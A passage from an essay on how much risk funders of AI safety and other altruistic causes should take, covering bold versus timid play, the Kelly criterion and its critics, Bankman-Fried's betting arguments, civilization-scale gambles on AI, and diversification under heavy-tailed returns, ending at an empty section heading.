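The alternative is timid play, with the same small stake every time. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, gives its chance of success. If the gambler wins each bet with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and starts with x units of the stake towards a target of a, the chance is

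((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

The table compares the two strategies for a gambler who has $10 and needs $100. The unfavourable odds are the gambler's odds when betting on red in American roulette, and the favourable odds are the house's odds on the same bet.

| Chance of winning each bet | Bold play | Timid play ($1 bets) |
|---|---|---|
| 47.4% | 8% | 0.005% |
| 52.6% | 12% | 65% |

The gambler starts with a tenth of the target in both rows, but the better strategy changes. Siegrist shows that under timid play, the chance of reaching the target is a convex function of the gambler's fortune at every level if the bets are unfavourable, and a concave one if they are favourable. On the S-shaped curve, the curvature depends on the starting point. So to justify bold play in the casino, a gambler with a low chance of survival must also believe that timid play loses money on average.

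For AI safety, patience would mean ordinary, incremental work. Someone who thinks that the danger grows faster than such work can reduce it is in the position of the first row. Someone who thinks that it reduces the danger a little each year is in the second, unless time is short. With favourable odds, timid play takes about 1,050 bets on average, and bold play takes about two. If the gambler had time for only four bets, timid play could not succeed at all, and bold play would succeed about 8% of the time. So a pessimist's case for gambling may depend more on deadlines than on the odds. (A gambler who has no target and no deadline, and simply wants a fortune to grow, would use the Kelly rule.)

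The theorem is also sensitive to its assumptions. Schweinsberg explains that bold play may not be the best strategy if the chance of winning depends on the gambler's current fortune, even if that chance is always below one half. He also proves that under some limits on bet size, a gambler can sometimes do better by staking slightly less than the maximum. Both conditions apply to real projects, since a field's chances of success depend on its resources and no single project can absorb all of them.

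### Yudkowsky's advice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded in 2022 that humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe. He advised judging actions by how much they raise the log-odds of survival, measured in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. He suggested thinking of this as helping humanity "die with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* questions this mindset, which its author finds demotivating, but not the goal of maximising the log-odds.

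Counting in bits is useful because people who disagree about how likely survival is can still agree that a project would double the odds. But the probability gained from one bit depends on the starting point. Raising a 50% chance of survival to 67% takes one bit, as does raising a 0.1% chance to 0.2%, but the first gain is 167 times as large. If funders don't know which situation they are in, projects that help in the first deserve much more weight. *Success without dignity* argues that humanity is in the middle of the curve, where the outcome could go many ways and extra effort is most valuable.

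Log-odds can also mislead when the choice involves a gamble. Averaging the outcomes of the ±2 gamble in log-odds gives an average change of zero, which implies indifference to the gamble at any starting point. But averaging the probabilities shows that the gamble raises the chance of survival from 5% to 14%, a gain of about 1.7 bits. Anyone who wants to maximise the chance of survival should average the probabilities. Averaging log-odds adds a value function that is concave at the pessimistic end, which cancels the convexity of the curve.

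Yudkowsky warned pessimists against arguing that a wild gamble must be worth trying because everyone is doomed otherwise. One reason was that people who reason this way seldom stop at one convenient assumption. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has less than a 1% chance of working. Another was that plans in an unfamiliar field usually work less well than they appear to, so one that seems to have a 40% chance may have almost none. Desperate schemes also take resources from work that could make use of unexpected good luck, and he thought most of them do active harm.

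In the ±2 gamble, these warnings apply to the success rate. Starting from a 5% chance of survival, a gamble that seems to have a 50% chance of success is attractive because it needs only 16% to break even. But if its true success rate is 10%, taking it lowers the average chance of survival to 3.4%. A plan chosen from many because it looked like the last hope is especially prone to the winner's curse, so it is quite possible that its true success rate is below 16% even if it seems to be 50%.

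### Effort, partial outcomes and a shared world

The S-shaped curve applies if effort adds to the log-odds of survival, which is a strong assumption when effort means money or people. If research has diminishing returns, it may be more realistic to assume that each doubling of total effort multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed factor. The case for gambling then depends on the size of that factor. The table shows a double-or-nothing bet on a field's entire resources, starting from a 5% chance of survival and assuming that survival is impossible with no effort.

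| Each doubling of effort multiplies the odds by | Chance after doubling | Average for double or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 8.7% |

With a factor of 2 or less, the chance of survival is concave in effort at every level, and even extreme pessimists should refuse the bet. With a factor of 4, it is convex only where the chance of survival is below 25%. The factor is higher when people know the difficulty of the problem more precisely. On this curve, someone as uncertain as Cotton-Barratt's 30% test requires would have a factor of about 1.45 or lower. So a pessimist who expects failure but has little idea how hard the problem is has no reason to gamble the field's resources at even odds. The argument for gambling applies only to someone who is fairly sure both that the problem is hard and how hard it is.

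This is consistent with the ±2 gamble, because a gamble that is even in log-odds can have a large expected gain in money. With a factor of 2, adding 2 to the log-odds means multiplying the field's resources by 7.4, and subtracting 2 means keeping about 14% of them. On average, the gamble multiplies resources by 3.8, and few real gambles are that favorable.

The curve also treats survival as all or nothing, with every failure equally bad. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) gives a case where a later failure is worse. A rock climber who is certain to fall would be better off without chalk, since chalk helps her climb to a height from which the fall is worse. Likewise, if an AI system is certain to fail, a safety measure that delays the failure until the system is more powerful does harm. The argument depends on that certainty. If the later failure is 100 times as bad, the measure still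 reduces the expected harm if it cuts the chance of any failure to below 1%. If it cuts the chance by less than that, it could make the average outcome worse even though it looks like a gain in log-odds. The curve also leaves out disasters that people survive, so a gamble that slightly raises the chance of survival but makes war or dictatorship much more likely looks good on it.

Pessimists and optimists also have to share the outcome of any gamble. Suppose the pessimists put the chance of survival at 5% and the optimists put it at 80%, and they agree on how the ±2 gamble would change the log-odds. The pessimists would expect the gamble to raise the chance to 14%, and the optimists would expect it to lower the chance to 66%. A third party who finds both views equally plausible would expect a fall from 42.5% to about 40%. Taking the gamble exposes the optimists to a risk they consider reckless,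 but vetoing it denies the pessimists what they see as their best hope.

If any group can act alone, the most pessimistic one decides for everyone, which is a version of the unilateralist's curse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the curse would affect the companies developing the most advanced AI even if they were purely altruistic.

Evidence about which group is right could be worth more than the gamble. In the example, a test that settled the question first would let everyone gamble if the true figure was 5% and hold back if it was 80%. The average chance of survival would then be about 47%, compared with 42.5% for never gambling and 40% for gambling without the test.

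## How much should be staked on a long shot?

The gambler with favourable odds did best with small stakes, but that gambler had a fixed target. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs published a betting rule for a gambler who simply wants a bankroll to grow. People have since applied it to blackjack, investment, charitable giving and the question of whether humanity should build advanced AI.

### The Kelly stake

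Suppose a gambler can repeat the same bet many times. Each round has a probability p of winning b dollars for every dollar staked, and otherwise the gambler loses the stake. If the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N rounds with W wins, a starting bankroll of V₀ has become

V₀ × (1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^(N − W)

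Over many rounds, the share of wins settles near p. Taking the logarithm and dividing by N then gives the growth rate per round:

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of the bankroll in a single round. It is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when pb/(1 + bf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f* = p − (1 − p)/b

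Kelly (1956) worked out the even-money case in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* for an imaginary gambler who hears baseball results early over an unreliable wire. *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) gives the formula for uneven odds. Its author, Edward Thorp, used the rule to size his bets while counting cards at blackjack.

For a double-or-nothing bet with a 60% chance of winning, b is 1 and the Kelly stake is 20%. The table compares it with other stakes for a gambler who starts with $1.

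| Stake each round | Long-run growth per round | Median after 100 rounds | Average after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | $4.50 | $7.20 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $7.50 | $51 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | −100% | $0 | $83 million |

The average final bankroll keeps rising with the stake, but the median peaks at a stake of 20%. Staking everything gives by far the highest average, but all of it comes from winning 100 bets in a row, which has a probability below 10^−22. At any stake above about 39%, the bankroll shrinks in the long run, even though every bet is favourable. Thorp shows that such a critical fraction always exists, and that if a gambler stays above it, the bankroll will fall towards zero with probability one.

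It isn't obvious to people how much to stake, even when they know the odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they were told came up heads 60% of the time. The payout was capped at $250. Betting a constant 10% to 20% of their money on heads would have reached the cap about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen of the 61 bet everything on a single flip.

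### Why the stake stays small

The second term of the formula, (1 − p)/b, is never negative, so the Kelly stake can never exceed p. A larger prize brings the stake closer to p.

| Chance of winning | Winnings per dollar staked | Expected profit per dollar | Kelly stake | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1 | $0.20 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1% | $1,000 | $9.01 | 0.90% | 1.4% |
| 1% | $1,000,000 | $9,999 | 1.00% | 8.6% |
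| 0.1% | $10,000 | $9.00 | 0.09% | 0.14% |

The long shot in the second row has an expected profit per dollar 45 times that of the coin in the first. The bankroll still grows more slowly with the long shot, because the gambler can safely stake so little on it. Multiplying the prize by a thousand raises that stake by only a tenth of a percentage point. Kelly's reasoning therefore supports extreme bets, but only with small stakes.

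This is a problem when a project has a minimum size. At the odds in the second row, repeatedly staking more than about 3.6% of the bankroll shrinks it in the long run. If a theory program with those odds needed 5% of a funder's money to work at all, a funder who follows Kelly should turn it down, despite an expected profit of $9 per dollar.

The right stake also depends on how well the funder knows the odds. Suppose the funder believes the chance is 1% when it is really 0.3%, a smaller error than in the old estimate for bednets. Each dollar staked still has an expected profit of about $2, but staking 0.9% of the bankroll shrinks it by 0.2% a round. Staking half as much would still let it grow slightly. Because the winner's curse makes such overestimates likely, many gamblers and investors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

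Gamblers who stake less than the full Kelly amount give up little growth. In the table for the 60% coin, half the Kelly stake keeps three-quarters of the growth. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, an online essay about donors and risk, gives the chance of having lost at least half the bankroll after 100 rounds with the same coin as 9.3% at the full Kelly stake and 0.58% at 40% of it.

### Kelly and Breiman against Samuelson

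The formula maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly wrote that the reason has "nothing to do with the value function", so in his view the formula does not suit only people who value money logarithmically.

In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman gave the claim a firmer basis in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. He proved that a gambler who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth will reach a very large target in fewer rounds, on average, than one who uses any substantially different strategy. With probability one, the ratio of the first gambler's wealth to the second's also grows without limit.

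The economist Paul Samuelson accepted these results but rejected the advice. In a 1979 article, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), he conceded that the Kelly gambler will almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". He argued that a strategy that almost certainly finishes ahead isn't necessarily better by a person's own standards.

Ten rounds with the 60% coin illustrate his point. A gambler who stakes everything each time finishes behind the Kelly gambler 99.4% of the time. But staking everything returns 6.2 times the starting bankroll on average, compared with 1.5 times for Kelly betting. Someone who values every dollar equally should prefer the higher average. This still holds over more rounds, and after 100 the gap between the averages is enormous.

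Less extreme value functions also lead to different stakes. Someone who values wealth at its square root should stake about 38% on each flip, just below the point at which the bankroll stops growing. After 100 rounds the median bankroll is only 1.1 times its starting value, but the expected square root is 7.1, compared with 4.4 at the Kelly stake. Someone whose value function is −1/w, where w is wealth, cares more about avoiding losses and should stake about 10%. Of these gamblers, only the one who values wealth logarithmically should stake exactly 20%.

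Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts that the objections are correct in theory. He illustrates one of them by simulating a gambler who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. In 1,000 trials at the Kelly stake, the median result was about $17,000. The gambler finished with more than $100,000 in 166 trials and with $18 in the worst. At half the Kelly stake, the median was about $8,000, the worst result was $145, and only one trial passed $100,000. Ziemba defends Kelly betting on the practical grounds that investors with many good opportunities and a long time ahead have done well with it, especially when they bet a fraction of the Kelly stake.

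*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) explains the disagreement by studying people who choose a strategy once and keep to it for a very long time. It proves that with value functions like the square root or −1/w, the best strategy is the Kelly strategy for a distorted set of odds. With the 60% coin, the square-root gambler bets as though heads came up 69% of the time, and the −1/w gambler as though it came up 55% of the time. The chance of at least 69% heads in 1,000 flips is about one in a billion, but such lucky runs contribute so much expected value that they determine the square-root gambler's best stake.

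Both sides accept the same theorems but disagree about how much those unlikely runs should count. People saving for their own retirement have good reason to care mainly about what will probably happen to them. An altruist has a weaker case for ignoring an unlikely success, because the people it would help matter as much as anyone else. Whether the altruist should follow Kelly depends on how much more good the extra money would do in the luckiest cases.

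### Grants without reinvestment

Kelly wrote that his theory requires a gambler who can reinvest winnings and vary the stake. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected profit. Over time he will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

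A foundation with a fixed annual budget for grants is in much the same position. A successful research grant produces knowledge but usually no money for the next round, and a failed one doesn't reduce next year's budget. So the growth argument gives the foundation no reason to limit a long shot to 0.9% of its budget, although diminishing returns might. The argument applies more directly to an endowment that is invested now and spent later. Many funders fall in between, because a visible success can attract new donors and a visible failure can drive donors away.

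### Bankman-Fried's case for near-linear value

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give his fortune away, made the best-known public case for staking more than the Kelly amount. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year.

Bankman-Fried set out the argument on Twitter in December 2020. Suppose someone with $100,000 gets a single chance at a bet that pays 10,000 times the stake but wins 10% of the time. The Kelly stake is about $10,000, but Bankman-Fried wrote that he would stake about $50,000 because his value function was closer to linear. He reasoned that a person who spends money on cars soon has enough cars, whereas he was going to donate his money, and the world's problems could absorb trillions. If value is the logarithm of the sum of one's own wealth and a trillion dollars, it rises almost linearly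 with wealth for anyone who has only millions.

Taken literally, that value function calls for staking the full $100,000. Bankman-Fried held half of it back for the separate reason that someone who loses everything can't take later opportunities. He also warned that a person who kept staking much more than $10,000 would probably "blow out". That overstates the danger, since this bet is so favourable that the bankroll would grow in the long run at any constant stake below about 62% of its value.

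Bankman-Fried repeated the case in interviews in 2022. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to him that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried agreed, in an exchange that Constantin quotes in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. He told Wiblin that returns to doing good don't diminish, because "more good is more good".

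Investors who read these interviews after the collapse found the attitude extraordinary. Haghani and White (2022), in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, consider an investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. They think most wealthy people would put in between 0.1% and 1% of their money, which is at or below the Kelly stake. Someone who valued money strictly linearly would put in everything. Even a person who staked 20% of their remaining money on each of 20 such investments in turn would have an 82% chance of losing about 99% of it. Haghani and White regard valuing money linearly as a legitimate personal preference, but they note that acting on it almost surely leads to going bust and that it can't justify misusing other people's money.

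*On Kelly and altruism* replies directly to the Twitter thread and finds a mistake in its use of the trillion-dollar figure. How much a donor should stake depends on the donor's share of all the money going to the cause, not on the size of the problem. Suppose a cause has $10 billion behind it, and a donor wants the total to grow as fast as possible. The Kelly stake on the 60% coin is 20% of the total, or $2 billion. A donor with $100 million should therefore stake all of it, whereas one with $5 billion should stake only 40%. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was among the largest donors to his favoured causes, so by this reasoning he should already have been staking a smaller share.

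A smaller stake can be better even for someone who values every life equally. *Extreme risk neutrality* describes a town where 1,024 people have a fatal parasite and each cure costs one gold coin. A donor with one coin can play double or nothing with a 51% chance of winning. If the donor has to stake everything each time, saving the whole town takes ten straight wins, which gives each resident a 1 in 840 chance of survival. Buying one cure immediately gives each resident a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the gamble is slightly better. But as a commenter on the essay pointed out, a donor who could stake one coin at a time would have about a 4% chance of saving everyone. As in the casino, the weakness of this timid play is that it is slow, taking about 2,000 bets on average. If the pharmacist allows only ten rounds, staking everything is best.

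### Whose bankroll counts?

The donor-pool argument assumes that other donors' money stays safe while one donor gambles. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned that assumption in an essay on investment for altruists. He began with the usual view that a small donor should be indifferent to risk, because one person's losses barely affect what a cause receives. But investors tend to share their risks. If two people hold different investments with similar returns, both can reduce their risk by swapping half their holdings. After enough trades, everyone holds something close to the whole market. When one donor loses 10%, the others have usually lost about 10% too, and people tend to give in proportion to what they have.

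A thousand donors with $10 million each, who all want their shared pool of $10 billion to grow, show how much this matters. If each has a separate 60% coin, they should all stake everything. About 600 of them will win, and the pool will almost certainly grow by between 10% and 30%. If they are all betting on the same coin, staking everything gives a 40% chance that the cause loses all its money, and each donor should stake only 20%. The donors are equally small in both cases. (Whether one funder should spread money over many bets is a separate question.)

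Christiano concluded that how much risk altruists should take depends on how quickly returns diminish as all donors together give more. He thought that logarithmic value was a fairly cautious assumption for most causes, and that altruists should therefore hold risky investments. He considered start-ups a special case. Founders can't easily sell off their risk, because investors want them to have a reason to work hard, so ordinary people demand a high reward for founding a company. An altruist can accept that risk for a smaller reward if the company's success has little to do with how much money other donors have.

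The economist Philip Trammell agreed about start-ups but drew a more cautious conclusion for everyone else. Start-ups tend to do badly when markets fall, so donors who own them add to the risk of the whole pool of donors' money. Suppose the best mix for the pool would be 60% shares and 40% bonds, and start-ups swing with the market twice as strongly as ordinary shares. A mix of 30% start-ups and 70% bonds has the same exposure to the market. If some donors' start-ups already make up 30% of the pool, the other donors should hold only bonds.

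Trammell also doubted that altruists' value functions are unusually close to linear. He argued that a donor who wants to support a group of poor households should be about as cautious with money as those households would be. And when markets rise, other donors and governments also have more to spend, so the cheapest opportunities may already be gone. One reader objected that donors aren't limited to a fixed group. With twice as much money they can help twice as many households, so the value of each extra dollar falls much more slowly for them than for any one family. The reader also thought the needs of the poor depend less on share prices than the needs of typical investors do. Trammell noted that donors willing to switch causes can move on when one cause runs short of good projects.

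The reader's objection is convincing for cash transfers, where there are far more poor families than donors can reach. It is weaker for AI safety, which has fewer projects ready for funding. *Extreme risk neutrality* argues that the second $100 million of AI safety research buys much less than the first, and advises the largest donors not to be indifferent to risk. AI safety also depends on a few large donors, some of whom hold shares in AI companies, so they are more likely to lose money at the same time.

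### The Merton share

Donors who hold an endowment in shares can turn these disagreements into numbers with a formula that Robert Merton derived in 1969. According to Elm Wealth (2017), Merton was 25 and writing a doctoral dissertation under Samuelson. The share of wealth to put into a risky investment is

(expected return − safe return) / (γ × σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the investment's return and γ is the investor's risk aversion. Linear value corresponds to a γ of 0, square-root value to ½, logarithmic value to 1, and −1/w to 2. If shares return 5 percentage points more than a safe asset and have a standard deviation of 20%, an investor with a γ of 1 should put in 125%, which means borrowing to invest. With a γ of 2 the share is 62.5%, and with a γ of 4 it is about 31%.

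Bankman-Fried was in effect arguing for a γ near 0. Christiano regarded a γ of 1 as cautious for most causes, and Trammell started from the risk aversion of ordinary households, which economists usually put above 1. If donors share risks, the formula applies to the whole pool, and each donor should consider what the others already hold.

With a γ of 1, the Merton share equals the Kelly stake for investments whose prices move in small steps. It is also close for the 60% coin, at 21% instead of 20%. But for the 1% chance of winning 1,000 times the stake, it is only 0.09%, a tenth of the Kelly stake. The formula reduces the stake for any variance, including variance from large gains, and nearly all the variance of a long shot comes from its prize. Funders can use the formula for a portfolio of shares but shouldn't use it to size a stake in a fat-tailed project.

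### Betting civilization

In a 2023 essay, *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to humanity as a whole by comparing two kinds of risky technology. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, some people will die in accidents, but everyone else can enjoy the successes. If people try ten technologies like AI at the same odds, and a bad result means extinction, the chance of surviving all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

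Bankman-Fried had accepted a similar gamble in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen's game offers a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and the player can keep playing double or nothing. Haghani and White quote Bankman-Fried's reply that repeated play might lead to "an enormously valuable existence". After ten rounds, there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and otherwise nothing is left. The average is 1.22 Earths, more than the one at the start, so someone who values every Earth equally should play.

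Alexander is right that a risk of extinction differs from a risk of accidents, but we can't use the Kelly formula to decide how much extinction risk to accept. A Kelly gambler responds to a risky bet by staking less, but a bet that risks extinction always stakes everything. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, anyone who took logarithmic value literally would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, whatever the benefit. Alexander doesn't go that far, and accepts that nearly every new technology carries some minute risk of catastrophe.

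To compare such gambles, we have to give extinction a finite value. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the present course of civilization 1, and success with AI some larger number M. A gamble with probability p of success is then better than the present course if pM is above 1. At even odds, success has to be worth more than twice as much as the present course. If each success in a series of ten even-odds gambles multiplies value by M, the series is worth (M/2)^10 on average, so the 1 in 1,024 chance of winning all ten doesn't by itself show that the series is a mistake.

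People disagree about how large M could be. A commenter on *Extreme risk neutrality* would choose an even chance of extinction or spreading to other galaxies over a guaranteed 100 million years of flourishing within the solar system. The essay largely ends up accepting very favourable gambles, if most of the world agrees to them and the prize is certain to be real. Neither condition clearly holds for AI. If the value function has an upper limit, later gambles are less attractive because there is less left to gain, but it may still favour the first.

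The stake may also be easier to divide than it looks. Developers can release weaker systems first, restrict what those systems can do and stop if something goes wrong. Each step then puts less at risk, as long as its failures are survivable and give warning of worse ones. But if weak systems behave well and only much stronger ones are dangerous, proceeding in steps does not divide the stake.

The number of gambles matters as much as the odds. At a 1% risk per gamble, the chance of surviving ten is 90%, but the chance of surviving 100 is 37%. If the first gamble has a 10% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving stays above 81% however long the series continues. AI might end the series if a safe and very capable system could protect people from later dangers. A single gamble at even odds would then leave a one-half chance of survival. But if success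 with one system only leads to a race to build the next, Alexander's multiplication applies.

Not building advanced AI is also risky, because a civilization without it could still destroy itself with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Suppose these other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, and that successful AI would remove them. A civilization that never builds AI then has about an even chance of lasting 700 years. One that builds AI today, with even odds of success or extinction, has about the same chance of lasting that long, but if it succeeds it can survive indefinitely.

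The realistic alternative to gambling today, though, is to gamble later at better odds. If 50 years of research would cut the risk from AI from 50% to 25%, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 71%, after counting other dangers in the meantime. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.05 percentage points. If the other dangers were ten times as great, the threshold would be about half a point. A country or company that waits alone may gain nothing, because others can still take the gamble, which puts everyone at risk. But if all of them would wait, even someone who values outcomes linearly, as Bankman-Fried did, should usually want them to, since a slightly better chance at an enormous prize is worth more than reaching it a few years earlier.

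## One extreme bet or many?

A funder who prefers long shots still has to decide how many to back, because that preference is not a reason to put all the money on one. A portfolio could consist of twenty risky projects, each outstanding in a single respect, with no compromise option among them.

### Twenty long shots

Suppose a funder has $20 million and knows of twenty projects that each cost $1 million and have a 5% chance of finding a method that works. Extra money doesn't improve any project's chances. If the projects succeed or fail independently, all twenty fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

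| What the funder backs | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 5% | 0.05 |
| Twenty independent projects | 64% | 1 |
| Twenty perfectly correlated projects | 5% | 1 |
| Four independent projects, if each needs $5 million | 19% | 0.2 |
| Twenty projects that need $5 million and get $1 million | 0% | 0 |

If the projects' outcomes are perfectly correlated, they all succeed or all fail. The average number of successes is still one, so a funder who values each success separately loses nothing on average. But if one working method is enough, as in a best-shot problem, nineteen of the twenty grants add nothing.

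A minimum budget makes concentration more attractive. A single project that could use the whole $20 million would need a 64% chance of success to match the twenty cheap projects, but only a 19% chance to match the four expensive ones.

Most real portfolios lie between independence and perfect correlation, and the number of separate premises behind the projects can matter more than the number of projects. Suppose all twenty projects rely on one premise about how AI models learn, which has a 25% chance of being true. Each project succeeds 20% of the time if the premise is true and never if it is false. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now about 25%, and adding more projects could not raise it above that. If the funder instead chose four groups of five projects, with each group relying on an unrelated premise, the chance would be 52%.

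### Averages when the mean is infinite

A funder who divides a budget equally among several bets gets the average of their results instead of the result of one. If the mean is finite, dividing the budget leaves the expected result unchanged and makes a very high result less likely, but if the mean is infinite, it makes a very high result more likely.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved this for independent draws from the same Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1 or below. If the funder gives shares θ₁, …, θₙ of the budget to n projects, with at least two shares above zero, then

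P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X₁ > x)

for every level x above the minimum. For example, with a tail index of 1 and a minimum of 1, a single draw exceeds x with probability 1/x. The average of two draws does so with probability 1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²). The average exceeds 2 about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a single draw, and exceeds 10 about 11.5% of the time, compared with 10%.

The catastrophe principle explains why the tail index matters. The average of n draws almost never exceeds a very high level x unless one draw exceeds nx. Each draw is n^α times less likely to exceed nx than to exceed x, but any of the n draws could do it, so the average is about n^(1−α) times as likely as a single draw to exceed x. With ten draws, it is a tenth as likely at a tail index of 2, about equally likely at 1, and three times as likely at 0.5.

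For losses, this is bad news. When people pool their catastrophic losses, each pays a smaller share of their own disaster but also pays for everyone else's. If the losses have an infinite mean, pooling makes each member more likely to run out of money, however large their reserves. For gains, the same inequality is good news, and Chen and colleagues mention profits from research and development as an example. A funder with ten such projects is more likely to reach any given target than a funder with one. This holds whether the value function is convex or concave, as long as it rises with the result and has a finite average. (With strictly linear value, both averages are infinite, so they can't rank the options.)

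The theorem also covers prizes that arrive only if some rare event occurs, as with a long shot. It allows some negative dependence too, as in a race where one team's victory makes the others' less likely. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later extensions to projects whose results have different distributions.

But the theorem never applies when the mean is finite, except in the trivial case where all the results are always equal. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) contrasts it with the ordinary case, in which diversification makes the total of independent finite-mean losses less spread out. Real projects have some maximum value, so their means are finite. If a Pareto distribution stops at a maximum, the average of ten draws still has the advantage for targets up to about a tenth of that maximum. Above that level, one enormous success among ten can't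 raise the average to the target by itself. A funder who will be satisfied only with a result near the maximum therefore has to concentrate.

### Venture capital returns

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, most of which fail, so their records are a natural test of this reasoning. Peter Thiel, whose early investment in Facebook returned about 2,200 times what he paid, advises investors to choose only seven or eight companies. *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) recommends nearly the opposite for the seed stage, the earliest round of funding, where it advises investing in every credible deal.

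Othman was head of data science at AngelList, a platform where investors fund start-ups together, and used data from thousands of its deals over seven years. Start-ups tend to grow fastest at first, and seed investments have the longest time to compound. Othman fitted a model with these two features to the data, and it implied that seed returns have a tail index below 1 once a company has lasted a little over five years. In simulations of ten-year periods, fewer than 10% of investors who picked their own deals beat an index of all the deals, even when they had some skill.

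In Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), Othman said that with such a distribution, picking more investments raises the expected return. Strictly speaking, the expected return is already infinite for one investment. Chen and colleagues proved that adding investments instead raises the chance of exceeding any particular return.

Othman also explained why the advice is hard to follow. The study in effect defined credible deals as "historical winning seed deals on AngelList", a definition that can't help investors choose new ones. A seed company may be two people, a slide deck and six months of part-time work. The advice is also weaker at later stages, where missing a good deal might mean missing a fivefold return instead of a 5,000-fold one.

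An estimate from actual returns gave a thinner tail than the model. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) estimated an exponent of about 2.3 from 1,808 early investments. That exponent describes the density, so the tail index is one lower, about 1.3, and the mean is finite. A lognormal distribution fitted the smaller gains well but made returns above 100 times virtually impossible, even though the best investment achieved one.

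Othman then compared a portfolio of all 1,808 investments with random portfolios of ten. The full portfolio beat 66% of the small ones before fees and 74% after fees. But every investment was equally likely to enter a small portfolio, so the small portfolios had the same average return before fees as the full one. Buying everything therefore improves the typical result without changing the average, which helps a funder who values each additional unit of success less than the last, but not one who values every unit equally.

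Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, looked at 10,665 real portfolios on the platform. Investors with more than five companies had a median return of 9.1% a year, and those with five or fewer had a median of zero. The average annual return also rose with the number of companies, which Koh and Othman interpret as evidence for an infinite mean.

However, the average annual return can rise even if the mean is finite, because an annual rate is a concave function of the final amount. Suppose an investment has an even chance of growing tenfold in five years (58% a year) or losing everything (−100%). Investors who each buy one such investment average −21% a year, while a large portfolio of these investments grows fivefold, or 38% a year. Koh and Othman suggest another explanation, that better investors make more deals.

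Spreading money is less attractive if investors can recognize the winners in advance. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) tested this in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, using data on 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors. They replaced each investment with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this a thousand times. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to have very high returns. Even the top-ranked investors did no better than luck alone would predict for their rank. Real portfolios were slightly less likely, by about 2%, to contain only companies that failed to raise more money.

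The test has two limits. Knicker and colleagues had no data on profits, so they measured how much more money a company raised in its next round, which misses most of an eventual thousandfold gain. The random portfolios also contained only companies that some venture capitalist had already funded. Investors may be good at rejecting hopeless companies even if they can't rank the rest.

There is some evidence of skill among angel investors, who invest their own money. *Are Some Angels Better than Others?* (Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues, 2024) found that most angel investments lose money, the average investment returns twice the amount invested, and the top 1% return more than 50 times that amount. The top 1% therefore account for at least a quarter of all the money returned. Differences between investors explained an important part of the variation in returns, and the better investors knew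 more about the company and its industry. Confidence is a less reliable guide than such knowledge. In AngelList's *The Truth About Check Sizing*, which covers more than 15,000 seed investments, fund managers' unusually small investments did best, probably because the most sought-after companies had little room for each investor.

For a funder of AI safety research, this evidence supports screening out hopeless or harmful projects and spreading money widely among the rest. But an investor can buy a tiny share of every start-up because other investors provide the rest of the money. A research project with only one funder may produce nothing if it gets a twentieth of the budget it needs.

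### Many small grants or a few large ones

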